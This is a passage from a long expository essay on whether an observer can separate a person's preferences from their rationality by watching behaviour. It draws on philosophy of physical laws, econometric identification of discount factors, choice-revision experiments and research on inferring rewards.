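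### Laws as the best summary

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world's actual history does settle what the laws are, because he took laws to be only a summary of that history. On his *best-system account*, we compare true descriptions of the world by how simple and informative they are. The laws are the regularities in the description that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Philosophers call such views "Humean", since Hume doubted that we can find any necessity in nature beyond the patterns of events.

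Lewis noticed that an odd choice of language would ruin the account. Suppose we invent a word, F, for anything that exists in a world exactly like ours. Then "everything is F" is a very short description that implies every fact about our world. To prevent this, Lewis allowed the basic terms to refer only to natural properties, such as mass and charge. He also hoped that our world is one where a single description comes out far ahead of the others by any reasonable standard of simplicity.

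Hall argues that the account fails even with natural properties. We could write the positions, masses and charges of all particles at one moment as decimals and interleave the digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. The resulting number encodes the complete state of the universe at that moment. If the laws of motion are deterministic, adding this "phony fundamental constant" to them fixes all of history, so the description is complete and only one constant longer. We can't reject the constant for being a messy number, because physicists already accept that constants of nature may have messy values. But the laws would then allow only what actually happens, as in Kokotajlo's split with empty conditions.

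Hall's remedy is to score the two parts of a theory differently. Both should be simple, but the initial conditions should also allow as many starting states as possible. The laws should determine as much as possible about what follows from each state, ideally the whole future and the whole past. Both of Kokotajlo's degenerate splits do badly on this test, because empty conditions allow only one starting state and idle laws don't determine what follows from any starting state.

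We could apply the same test to the coffee drinker by looking for a simple planner that gives a definite answer for any reward function. The test would count against pair (c), whose planner must contain the drinker's entire policy. But pair (a), on which the drinker never makes a mistake, would do extremely well, because its short planner leaves all the complicated detail to the rewards, just as physicists accept complicated detail in the world's initial conditions. Pair (b) would do equally well. The intended pair (d) needs a longer planner, so a standard that works in physics would favor pairs (a) and (b) over it.

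Hall doesn't think Lewis's followers can easily adopt his remedy in physics either. If the actual events are all there is to know, it is hard to see why a theory should get credit for allowing many starting states that never occurred. The preference makes sense if facts about what would have happened are a separate part of reality, which Lewis denied. Barry Loewer, who defends the best-system account, suggested to Hall that the phony constant fails because someone who learned its first billion digits could still predict almost nothing, whereas approximately correct laws of motion are very useful. Hall finds this promising, but points out that the total mass of the universe would also be useful to know and isn't a law.

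Dewar and Weatherall reject all Humean views. They argue that if laws only summarize what happens, we have no reason to expect a summary of events near Earth to hold in circumstances that nobody has created before. Chen thinks that Lewis's opponents have a similar problem, because laws that exist independently of events could also take any form. Both sides therefore have to assume that the laws are probably simple.

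### Was the start of the universe a law?

The line between laws and conditions is hardest to draw at the beginning of the universe. Ice melts in warm water, and we never see the water separate back into ice and warm water, although the basic laws of motion allow both. Physicists describe melting as an increase in *entropy*, roughly a measure of disorder. To explain why entropy keeps increasing, many assume that the universe began with very little of it. Philosophers call this assumption the Past Hypothesis.

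According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), Richard Feynman, Sheldon Goldstein and Roger Penrose seem to treat the Past Hypothesis as an additional law. Others regard it as an initial condition and think initial conditions don't need explaining.

Lewis's account offers a reason to call the Past Hypothesis a law. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) describes a proposal by David Albert and Loewer that combines the laws of motion with the Past Hypothesis and a rule for how probable each exact starting state was. These additions complicate the description only slightly and allow it to explain why entropy increases. *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) argues that Lewis should accept the Past Hypothesis as a law, and contrasts this with Tim Maudlin's view that only laws about how things change can be fundamental.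 Hall's revised standard supports the opposite conclusion, because it counts against any theory that restricts how the universe could have started.

*Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) explains that physicists usually define laws to exclude the starting state, because they expect laws to describe change. It adds that people who think laws are more than summaries may see little gain in Lewis's approach, since calling a surprising fact a law doesn't make it less surprising.

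These disagreements weaken another of Armstrong's replies, because the division between laws and initial conditions is clear enough for a thrown ball but not for the universe as a whole. He said that every physical theory he knew of has a clear division of this kind, and that it is natural in a way that splitting a person into preferences and rationality is not. He added that if he and Kokotajlo had different intuitions about this, the analogy wouldn't bring them closer.

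Chen gives another example, from electromagnetism. We normally say that the world contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field. We could instead say that it contains only the particles, and move the field into the laws by writing down its exact strength at every place and time. Every experiment would come out the same, provided we read the results from particle positions. Chen rejects the second version because its laws would be hugely complicated. But as Kokotajlo's splits show, a program could compute those laws from the simpler theory and be only slightly longer than one for the simpler theory. Chen's judgment depends on considering the laws alone rather than the total length of laws and contents together.

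Laws are easier to learn than planners because physicists can vary the inputs, for example by starting a particle at different speeds. They can't start the universe again with higher entropy, so in this respect the problem is like the coffee drinker's, with only one input. However, much less depends on the answer. The two sides disagree about whether the universe could have started in disorder, but both expect ice to melt, and they can agree about what would have happened if someone had posted the launch codes.

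### Simple laws and complicated people

The last reply, from a commenter, is that physics probably follows the same simple rule whatever the starting state, whereas people probably don't have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. The commenter thought this was why counterfactual questions are easier to answer in physics.

Chen's work shows that the first half of this reply assumes a lot. As with grue, past observations fit both "force equals mass times acceleration" and a rule that switches to a much messier equation on some future date. Requiring a law to be the same everywhere and always doesn't rule out the second rule, because it is a single law with the date written into it. Chen concludes that we need to assume the laws are reasonably simple, and that nothing more basic justifies this assumption. The commenter makes this assumption in being confident of a simple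 rule. Successful experiments support that confidence only for people who already consider the messier rules improbable.

The second half is a claim about brains. It may well be true, and Kokotajlo expects so too, but the gap would exist even if it were false. Suppose an engineer builds a robot with a written reward function and a separate program that tries to maximize it. Someone who only watches the robot could still describe it as wanting the opposite and always choosing the worst option. Its behavior therefore doesn't reveal what the engineer wrote, even though the robot has the separate parts that people may lack.

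## Would watching people in more situations close the gap?

An observer can change the coffee drinker's surroundings and watch what happens, but can't give the drinker a new reward function. How much these observations help depends on what the observer already knows about the drinker's rationality.

### Choosing the situations

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can put someone in one environment after another. They assumed the person always behaves optimally and has rewards that stay the same throughout and depend only on where the person ends up.

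They divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only how we write the rewards down, as when we double them all or add 1 to each. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, describe the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two reward functions fit the behavior in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behavior in others.

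In one of Amin and Singh's examples, someone in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding and happens to lie on the way. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the person goes to y when it is within 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away, then y must be rewarding too. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares, with rewards of 10 for one square, 1 for five others and 0 for the rest. Even the best method that used observations from only one maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

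An observer who can design any environment needs few experiments to learn how much a person values each outcome. The first experiments offer choices between pairs of outcomes to find the person's favorite and least favorite. Suppose these are coffee, with a reward of 1, and hot water, with a reward of 0. The observer then offers a choice between tea and a gamble that gives either coffee or hot water. If the person prefers tea to a 50 percent chance of coffee, but prefers a 75 percent chance of coffee to tea, then tea has a reward between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further choice halves the range. One experiment can include a choice like this for every outcome. With 1,024 outcomes, the observer therefore needs about 10 experiments to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 10 to estimate the rewards of all the others to within a thousandth.

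No experiment can rule out that a person values all outcomes equally, so Amin and Singh require their method to succeed only for people who prefer some outcomes to others.

### Why the planner has to be known

Suppose the experiments show that tea is worth 0.6. A second person always chooses the worst option, and for them hot water is worth 1, coffee 0 and tea 0.4. Offered tea or a 75 percent chance of coffee, the first person compares 0.6 with 0.75 and takes the gamble. The second compares 0.4 with 0.25, picks the lower number and also takes the gamble. The two people make the same choice in every other experiment. We therefore can't learn from thirty experiments which of the two we are watching, although if we already knew, we could use them to measure that person's rewards very precisely.

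The same is true of any other planner. We can treat the environment as part of the state, so that "in the second maze, at the third corner" is one state. What a person would do in every environment is then one large policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it.

Observing people in more situations can still count against particular accounts. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea, tea over hot water, and hot water over coffee. No fixed ranking of the drinks makes all three choices best, unless the person values the drinks equally. Amin and Singh's method would therefore conclude that the person doesn't care what they drink. Most people would say that one of the choices was a mistake, though the choices don't show which one. Or perhaps the person's taste for each drink depends on what else is on offer, and they made no mistake. So more observations can refute the claim that people are fully rational,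 but only if we first restrict what their rewards may depend on. Pair (a), on which the coffee drinker never errs, has no such restriction, so it fits any behavior.

### What a known planner leaves open

Suppose we know the planner and the whole policy, but only for one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the three most common assumptions about people: that they behave optimally, that they are noisily rational, or that they maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their behavior random. The bonus is meant to capture a preference for plans that still work after a small mistake.

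For a noisily rational person making a single choice with no later consequences,

ln(P(coffee) / P(no coffee)) = λ × (value of coffee − value of no coffee),

where λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone has coffee on 73 percent of mornings, the left side is about 1. With λ = 1, coffee is worth 1 more than no coffee, and with λ = 2 it is worth half as much more. With λ = −1 it is worth 1 *less*, and the person usually picks the worse option. The standard model takes λ to be positive, and no number of mornings could confirm this.

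Given that assumption, for both of the planners that include randomness, the person's policy determines how their reward function ranks all possible policies in the same environment. If the person is optimal, we learn which policies are best, but except in the very simplest environments we can't tell how the others rank, because the person makes no mistakes that would show how bad the alternatives are.

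The difficulty comes when we apply what we have learned to a new situation. Imagine a machine with a button that gives coffee half the time and tea half the time. One person values coffee at 50 and tea at −49, and another values coffee at −49 and tea at 50. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 on average to both, so both prefer it to a glass of juice they value at 0.4. If the machine instead gives coffee 51 percent of the time, pressing the button is worth 1.49 on average to the first person and −0.49 to the second, who should now choose the juice.

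Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in what actions lead to, however slight. Some reward functions that fit the old behavior are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's scale allows. They prove the same for a change in how heavily the person discounts the future, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. However, this ambiguity is experimental, because if we know the planner, we can watch both people use the adjusted machine and see which of them switches to juice. Cao and colleagues had already shown, for the planner with the randomness bonus, that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity.

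### When the assumption about rationality is wrong

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of how people's preferences lead to their behavior, so they also asked how wrong a model can be before it misleads us.

Suppose we assume that someone is noisily rational, but their real planner is different. We can still learn which policies are best for them, but only if they take every action at least occasionally and, in each situation, take the best action most often. To learn how they rank all policies, we can be wrong only about λ. If we instead assume that they behave optimally, we can't be wrong about their planner at all. Small errors about how someone discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can make the inferred reward function very wrong.

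Pair (d) fails the first of these conditions because, under it, the coffee drinker usually makes the worse choice on tired mornings. Each tired morning would only make an observer who assumes noisy rationality more confident that the drinker wants coffee then.

The obvious remedy is a planner that includes people's known biases, such as impatience. Most methods assume *exponential* discounting, in which each further month of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. People seem closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16, and the later benefits 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the three steps,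 the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining beats going home, which is worth 0. But once the person has joined, the weights start again from 1, so exercising and its benefits are together worth −16 + 15 = −1, and the person goes home. In Skalse and Abate's terms, a *naive* person fails to foresee this, a *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins, and a *resolute* person joins and sticks to the plan.

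A second naive person might enjoy joining (1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get no later benefit from it. This person also joins and goes home, with the same margins of 1 for joining and −1 for exercising. If their choices were noisy, the two people would therefore still have the same probability of making each choice. But without discounting, the first person gains 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best by joining and going home. An assistant trying to help them overcome their impatience should encourage only the first to exercise.

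Skalse and Abate prove that cases like this are nearly universal. In any environment where the person's decisions eventually end and their actions affect what happens, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two ways of discounting treat the first delay alike. So even if we know someone's bias exactly, unlimited data from one environment may not tell us what they would want without it. We could separate the two gym members by offering them the benefits without the exercise, but we would again need to know the planner to interpret their answers. Skalse and Abate add that when people's preferences change over time, it isn't clear what counts as the best policy. The first member wants to exercise before joining and wants to go home afterwards, so someone has to decide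 which wish should count.

### Predicting an agent whose goal we know

The reverse question is how well we could predict an agent's behavior in new situations if we knew its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system has a correct picture of what its actions do in the environments where we have watched it, that it maximizes expected benefit, and that we can observe this benefit. Even then, we don't know the system's internal model of the world, so we can often only narrow down what it will do in a new situation.

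In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and someone wants to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. Several internal models fit everything the system has done but lead to different choices for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage its model gives one treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so we can't rule out either choice. Watching the system in more environments narrows such ranges. But if the system learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule anything out.

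Bellot and his coauthors then drop the assumption that we can observe the goal. Suppose we see only a health marker, and when it shows that a patient is well, the patient is also well by the system's own standard at least 90 percent of the time. The range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If we assume nothing about how the marker relates to the goal, the range covers the whole scale. The ignorance that remains when we can observe the goal is the ordinary kind, and we can reduce it by watching the system treat patients who take the second drug. To reduce the ignorance that comes from not observing the goal, Bellot and his coauthors need an assumption about the goal.

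### Economists and the discount factor

Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades. Suppose someone prefers 10 dollars now to 15 dollars next month. At least two explanations fit this choice. They may discount the future by more than a third, which makes the later sum worth less than 10 dollars to them today. Or they may discount it by only a tenth but expect to have less use for money next month, so that the 15 dollars will be worth less than 11.10 dollars to them when it arrives.

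Economists say that data *identify* a quantity if enough data, under stated assumptions, would fix its value. Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, proved that choices alone don't identify the *discount factor*, the weight people give to next period's benefits compared with this period's. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain the result and a common remedy. In these models, people foresee the consequences of their choices correctly and maximize present enjoyment plus discounted future enjoyment, apart from random influences. For a driver deciding whether to buy gas, the standard version gives

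ln(P(buy) / P(don't buy)) = enjoyment now + δ × future gain,

where δ is the discount factor and both terms compare buying with not buying. The left side comes from the data. Whatever δ we choose, we can work out the future gain and then set the enjoyment equal to whatever is left over. Every discount factor from 0 up to 1 therefore fits every possible set of choices perfectly. As in the proof of Theorem 1, one unknown is free to absorb whatever the other leaves unexplained.

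Abbring and Daljord describe a study by Rossi of drivers who collect points toward a reward and buy gas more often as they get closer to it. Suppose a driver with few points buys half the time, and one with many points buys 71 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, I assume that buying adds 0.5 to the value of the future for the driver with few points and 1.5 for the driver with many, whatever the discount factor. The last column shows what would happen if the station doubled the reward and this doubled those gains.

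| Discount factor | Enjoyment of buying with few points | Enjoyment of buying with many points | Chance of buying with many points if the reward doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 84% |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 90% |

The usual remedy is an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that something affects the future but not present enjoyment. A tank of gas takes a driver just as far whether they have many points or few, so it seems reasonable to assume that they enjoy it equally. Under that assumption, only a discount factor of 0.9 fits.

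The discount factor is usually harder to determine, because the future gain itself depends on it. Someone who cares little about a big difference in the future can behave just like someone who cares a lot about a small one. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction. In general, a restriction leaves a finite number of candidates if we ignore values extremely close to 1, and a second restriction may eliminate all but one.

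Economists have a similar problem measuring impatience. In Richard Thaler's example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. A common model of this adds a second number, β, to the discount factor δ, and β reduces the weight of everything after today. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that any pair of values for β and δ fits any set of choices, given suitable assumptions about how much people enjoy each option. Two exclusion restrictions usually reduce the possibilities to a few pairs. Even then, realistic amounts of data give good estimates of the product β × δ but poor estimates of β and δ separately. This matters because many people would call a β below 1 a bias.

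Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for reversals like the one in Thaler's apple example, or for people who pay to restrict their own future choices, such as by locking up their savings. This is good advice because ordinary patience wouldn't produce such behavior. The approach still relies on an assumption about enjoyment, because someone unusually hungry today could make Thaler's choices without any bias.

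### Do economists test these assumptions?

According to Abbring and Daljord, researchers usually just set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95, or choose a convenient formula for enjoyment that happens to determine the discount factor. Many give no economic reason for their choice. Researchers also commonly set the enjoyment of one option, such as not buying, to zero. They can't refute this assumption by observing choices, but it can affect their predictions about new policies.

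An exclusion restriction is better because data can refute it. If drivers bought less gas as they got closer to the reward, only a negative discount factor would fit, and we would have to conclude that the restriction or some other part of the model was wrong. But data can also fit a false restriction. Suppose drivers really have a discount factor of 0.5 and enjoy buying gas more as their points add up, as in the middle row of the table. An economist who assumes equal enjoyment will find a discount factor of 0.9 and a perfect fit. Abbring and Daljord say we must then argue for the assumption "on other grounds". Those grounds look weak in one of their examples, Rust's well-known study of when a manager replaced the engines of his buses. There the restriction would require that a bus cost the same to run at two different mileages.

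The station could also double the reward. If enjoyment doesn't depend on the size of the reward, the three rows predict different sales, and the station's records would show which is right. Much of the economists' problem is experimental ambiguity, which they can reduce by finding or creating new situations. To that extent it is an ordinary scientific problem. Assumptions about what stays the same between situations are common in every science.

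However, every row of the table relies on the assumption that drivers maximize. As with pair (b), we could reverse every sign and say that drivers choose what they like least, apart from the same random influences. Each purchase would be as likely as before, with the old reward or the new one. No exclusion restriction can separate the two accounts, because a restriction that holds for one set of enjoyments also holds for its negative. Economists assume that people tend to pursue what they value, but they cannot test this by observing choices.

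This partly supports the objection to Armstrong and Mindermann, since a successful science relies on the kind of assumption they describe. But economists can leave it untested when they only want to predict what people will buy. They need it when they say what is good for people, as Gillingham and colleagues did when they concluded that a change in Denmark's car taxes could leave most citizens better off. Sales after a reform could confirm their predictions about purchases, but couldn't confirm that conclusion. If Danes chose the cars they liked least, sales would be the same, but the gains the model calculates from their choices would be losses.

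## Can statements, known goals or brain data favor one explanation?

Economists can't learn from sales whether drivers pursue what they value. They could get information that sales records lack by asking drivers, watching them work toward a known goal, or studying their brains. But to use this information to favor one decomposition over another, economists need a *bridging assumption*, which is a normative assumption about what they can infer from it.

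### Asking people what they want

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem, because an explanation of a person should fit everything we have observed, including what the person says. People say, for example, that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Such a remark describes a want and a failure to act on it, so it seems to rule out pair (a), on which people never make mistakes, and pair (c), on which they want nothing. The commenter saw this as a difference from physics, because physicists can't ask the universe how to divide it into laws and initial conditions.

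Armstrong answered that a remark is also behavior, and that we still have to work out whether the person is telling the truth. In *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) he makes the same point about psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias. He argues that one of the simplest explanations of all this writing is that people are always rational and write whatever suits them, like a politician giving a dishonest speech.

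Suppose the coffee drinker says "I'd rather not be having this" over every cup on a tired morning. The remark is now part of the policy, and it is consistent with all four pairs. Under (a), the drinker wants both to have the coffee and to complain about it. Under (b), they dislike doing both but do them anyway. Under (c), the remark is a reflex. The drinker means it only under (d).

The remark counts against wanting coffee only if we make the bridging assumption that people usually report their wants correctly. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the drinker wants coffee when tired, and assumes that people get such reports right 80 percent of the time. The remark then has an 80 percent chance if the drinker doesn't want coffee and a 20 percent chance if they do, so the odds move to 4 to 1 against wanting it. An observer who assumed that people say the opposite of what they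 want 80 percent of the time would move to 4 to 1 in favor. The odds between (d) and the version of (a) that includes complaining don't change for either observer, because both accounts predicted the remark.

Still, the commenter is right that statements are valuable, because one assumption about when people speak truthfully could turn millions of remarks into evidence. Armstrong hopes for something similar. In his optimistic scenario, programmers give a learning system a few labeled examples, such as a case labeled "bias" in which an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay. The system uses these to work out roughly what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers for what they report about people, not just as examples of how psychologists behave.

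In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few labels aren't enough. He argues that the influence of an irrelevant number is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A system might therefore classify it correctly in the labeled case and wrongly everywhere else. A cleverer system would do no better, because the examples don't show how to separate biases from preferences. More reading wouldn't necessarily help either. Armstrong quotes a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A reader can't learn what Herodotus wanted from this remark without judging whether he meant it literally and how his experience shaped it, and those judgments already require an understanding of preferences and biases.

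In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. He reasoned that their wants are the same in both cases, so differences can reveal biases. For example, people give the future less weight when they act than when they say how they would like to act. Martin thinks a system would then need fewer labels, but still some. That seems right, because a difference between action and approval doesn't show which one is biased. Someone may approve of exercise because it is respectable and watch television because they like it. The comparison would also miss a bias that affects both equally.

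Developers often train chatbots on people's stated preferences between two answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that any such method must assume, openly or not, how people's stated preferences follow from their reward functions. They tested whether they could influence people to state their preferences in the way a method assumes. This is sensible, since it may be easier to make an assumption true than to find one that already is. But we can check whether it has become true only in cases where we already know the reward function.

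### Letting people correct their choices

Another way to ask people what they want is to show them their own choices and let them change their minds. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices, which Savage later described as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
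|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safe | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, as many people do. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, and for the other tickets the two choices are identical. According to Savage's own *sure-thing principle*, someone who takes the safe option in one choice should therefore take it in the other. After thinking this over, he reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because a prudent person may care a lot about certainty when it is available.

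In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would side with Savage or Allais. They gave 29 people a version of the two choices, showed each person an argument for the opposite behavior, and asked them to choose again. Violating Savage's principle was still the most common pattern. The money was imaginary and the group small. Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people violated the principle before they read an argument, and 61 did so afterwards. Many had changed their minds, but in both directions. After reading Savage's argument, 53 percent switched to following the principle, while 38 percent of those who read Allais's argument switched to violating it.

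In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favorable to Savage. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six general rules of rational choice and asked whether they wanted each rule to make choices for them. One rule is that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. On average, about 85 percent of people accepted each rule.

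Everyone then chose between lotteries that were likely to tempt them into breaking the rules. For instance, someone might pick a 20 percent chance of $10 out of three lotteries, but prefer a 40 percent chance of $6 when the third lottery was removed. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't (30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent). Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

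Some people might accept any rule an experimenter shows them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Under one reversed rule, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. On average, only 11 percent of people accepted the reversed rules. The table shows how people dealt with the conflicts.

| | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
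|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed rules (124 conflicts) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes. Their key assumption, which they state explicitly, is that a choice was a mistake if people revise it to make their decisions consistent. They consider this reasonable because people have more information when they revise than when they first choose.

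The reversed rules are a good test of whether people merely obey. In 20 percent of the conflicts with a reversed rule, people changed their choices to fit it even though the rule made no sense, so some of the 47 percent probably reflects obedience or confusion. In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested one standard rule and its reverse. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of the conflicts with each, so those revisions are poor evidence that anyone had recognized a mistake.

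Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how many violations are mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the rules, but find evidence for only two of the six rules that people regard violations as mistakes. They suggest that the other rules may be so demanding that people don't recognize a violation even when someone points it out.

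Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure by leaving out the reversed rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison, and by letting people revisit all their choices instead of only the conflicting ones. They also picked lotteries that people might have a reason to choose "wrongly". For example, two lotteries each give a 20 percent chance of €30, but one gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the other only 38 percent. The first is clearly better, but the outcomes are linked so that someone who takes it has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same odds and smaller prizes, 42 percent of people chose the worse lottery. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if people stuck to it and rejected the rule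 in the end. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

Someone who takes the worse lottery may dislike regret so much that it is the right choice for them, or fear of regret may have distracted them from the odds. Experiments that ask people to reconsider such choices show which ones they keep. We can treat those as what people want only if we assume that reflection helps people choose what they want. The opposite assumption, that reflection makes choices worse, fits every revision equally well. It is sometimes plausible, since a clever argument can talk someone out of a harmless pleasure. The experiments also show that the share of choices counted as mistakes depends on how people are asked to reconsider, and we can't pick the right procedure without a view about which kind of reflection to trust.

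### Learning how people err when the goal is known

We could instead watch people pursue a goal we already know, learn how they go wrong, and use this to interpret what they do when we don't know the goal. In the theorem's terms, we would learn the planner from cases where the reward function is known, then use that planner to infer unknown reward functions.

Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 in simple environments with a limited number of states. They trained a neural network to predict policies from the reward functions that produced them, which made the network a model of the planner. To infer the reward function behind a new policy, they adjusted a guess step by step until the network predicted that policy.

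Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without a model of the planner. Their training data cover many tasks. For each task, the data contain some recorded behavior and a sample of situations labeled with their true rewards. One part of the system condenses the behavior into a short numerical code for the task. Another part takes this code and a situation and predicts the situation's reward. Training adjusts both parts to make the average of

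(predicted reward − true reward)²

as small as possible. The behavior doesn't have to be good, or even an attempt at the task. Someone who only points at a cup still gives a clue that they want it.

The system scored close to the maximum on a test that Shah and colleagues used. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as picking up an object and moving it, the system inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, no method can do better with the same behavior. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because here the observer has labels as well as behavior.

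The proof requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Suppose we pay the coffee drinker €5 each time they press the correct button of two and, to match pair (d), they press the wrong one 5 percent of the time when rested and 80 percent of the time when tired. If they choose breakfast with the same error rates, someone who doesn't want coffee is four times as likely to have it on a tired morning as someone who does. After seeing the drinker have coffee on ten tired mornings, an observer who started with even odds would put the odds that the drinker doesn't want coffee at about a million to one (4¹⁰).

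Given this bridging assumption, more data favors the intended explanation. But if tiredness confuses the drinker about buttons and not about breakfast, they would want the coffee, and the same ten mornings would make the observer almost certain of the wrong answer.

We can test part of the assumption. If the drinker's errors with buttons let us predict their errors in card games and driving tests, where we also know their goals, their way of making mistakes probably carries over quite widely. We can't run the same test on breakfast, because we would have to know what the drinker wants for breakfast. Schwarzer and colleagues can check their system's answers because they have the true reward functions for their tasks.

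When we label the data, we also assume that the drinker wants the money, though we know only what we are paying them to do. If we reversed the sign of every label, the system would learn to infer the opposite rewards just as accurately, and nothing in the recorded behavior would reveal the problem. Assumptions about what people want are usually safe. For example, Schwarzer and colleagues mention researchers who estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable, which few people would dispute.

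### Looking inside the brain

Two people could behave identically in every situation and still have different brains, so brain data could distinguish between explanations that fit everything people say and do equally well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless we also had a rule for inferring a person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

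Armstrong replied by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge: what a system does, how its parts work, and what the parts mean. Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, but he thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing between them. Getting from how the parts work to what they mean is harder, because someone with a complete diagram of the mechanism could still label its parts "beliefs" and "preferences" in several ways. They could also draw the boundaries so that the part labeled "preferences" does almost nothing, which amounts to pair (c).

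A robot with a written reward function is an easy case, because anyone who opens it up will find a table of numbers and a program that picks the action with the highest number. This refutes the claim that the robot acts on reflex. But someone could still insist that the robot wants low numbers and that its program picks the wrong action every time. To reject that, we have to assume that a machine wants what its program selects, which almost everyone would accept for a robot.

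People are harder, because many processes affect each of their choices. Scientists might find one process in the coffee drinker's brain that predicts how pleasant the next hour will be and another that predicts how well the drinker will sleep, and find that tiredness weakens the second. This discovery would refute the reflex account and might help predict what the drinker would do if offered decaf. But supporters of (a) and (d) could agree about every detail of the brain and still disagree about what tiredness does. A supporter of (d) would say that it stops the drinker from acting on their concern about sleep, and a supporter of (a) would say that it makes the drinker care less about sleep. Kokotajlo expects that once we understand the brain better, there will be similar disputes about which of its components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass.

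Armstrong suggests adding general assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs. A commenter thought that the labels might require fewer assumptions, because separating a system's goals from everything else often makes the system simpler to describe. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, for example, we only need to change which net each team is attacking. That is a good reason to expect something like goals in any useful model of a hockey team, but it doesn't help much with the coffee drinker, because "they want something else when tired" is about as simple as "they choose badly when tired".

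We might instead look for the part of the brain behind people's theory of mind and use a copy of it to supply the labels. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a learning system could find this part using a few examples and an encyclopedia article. In his pessimistic scenario, the part is so entangled with the rest of the brain that we would already need to understand how people judge one another to find it.

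### Are these assumptions like Duhem's?

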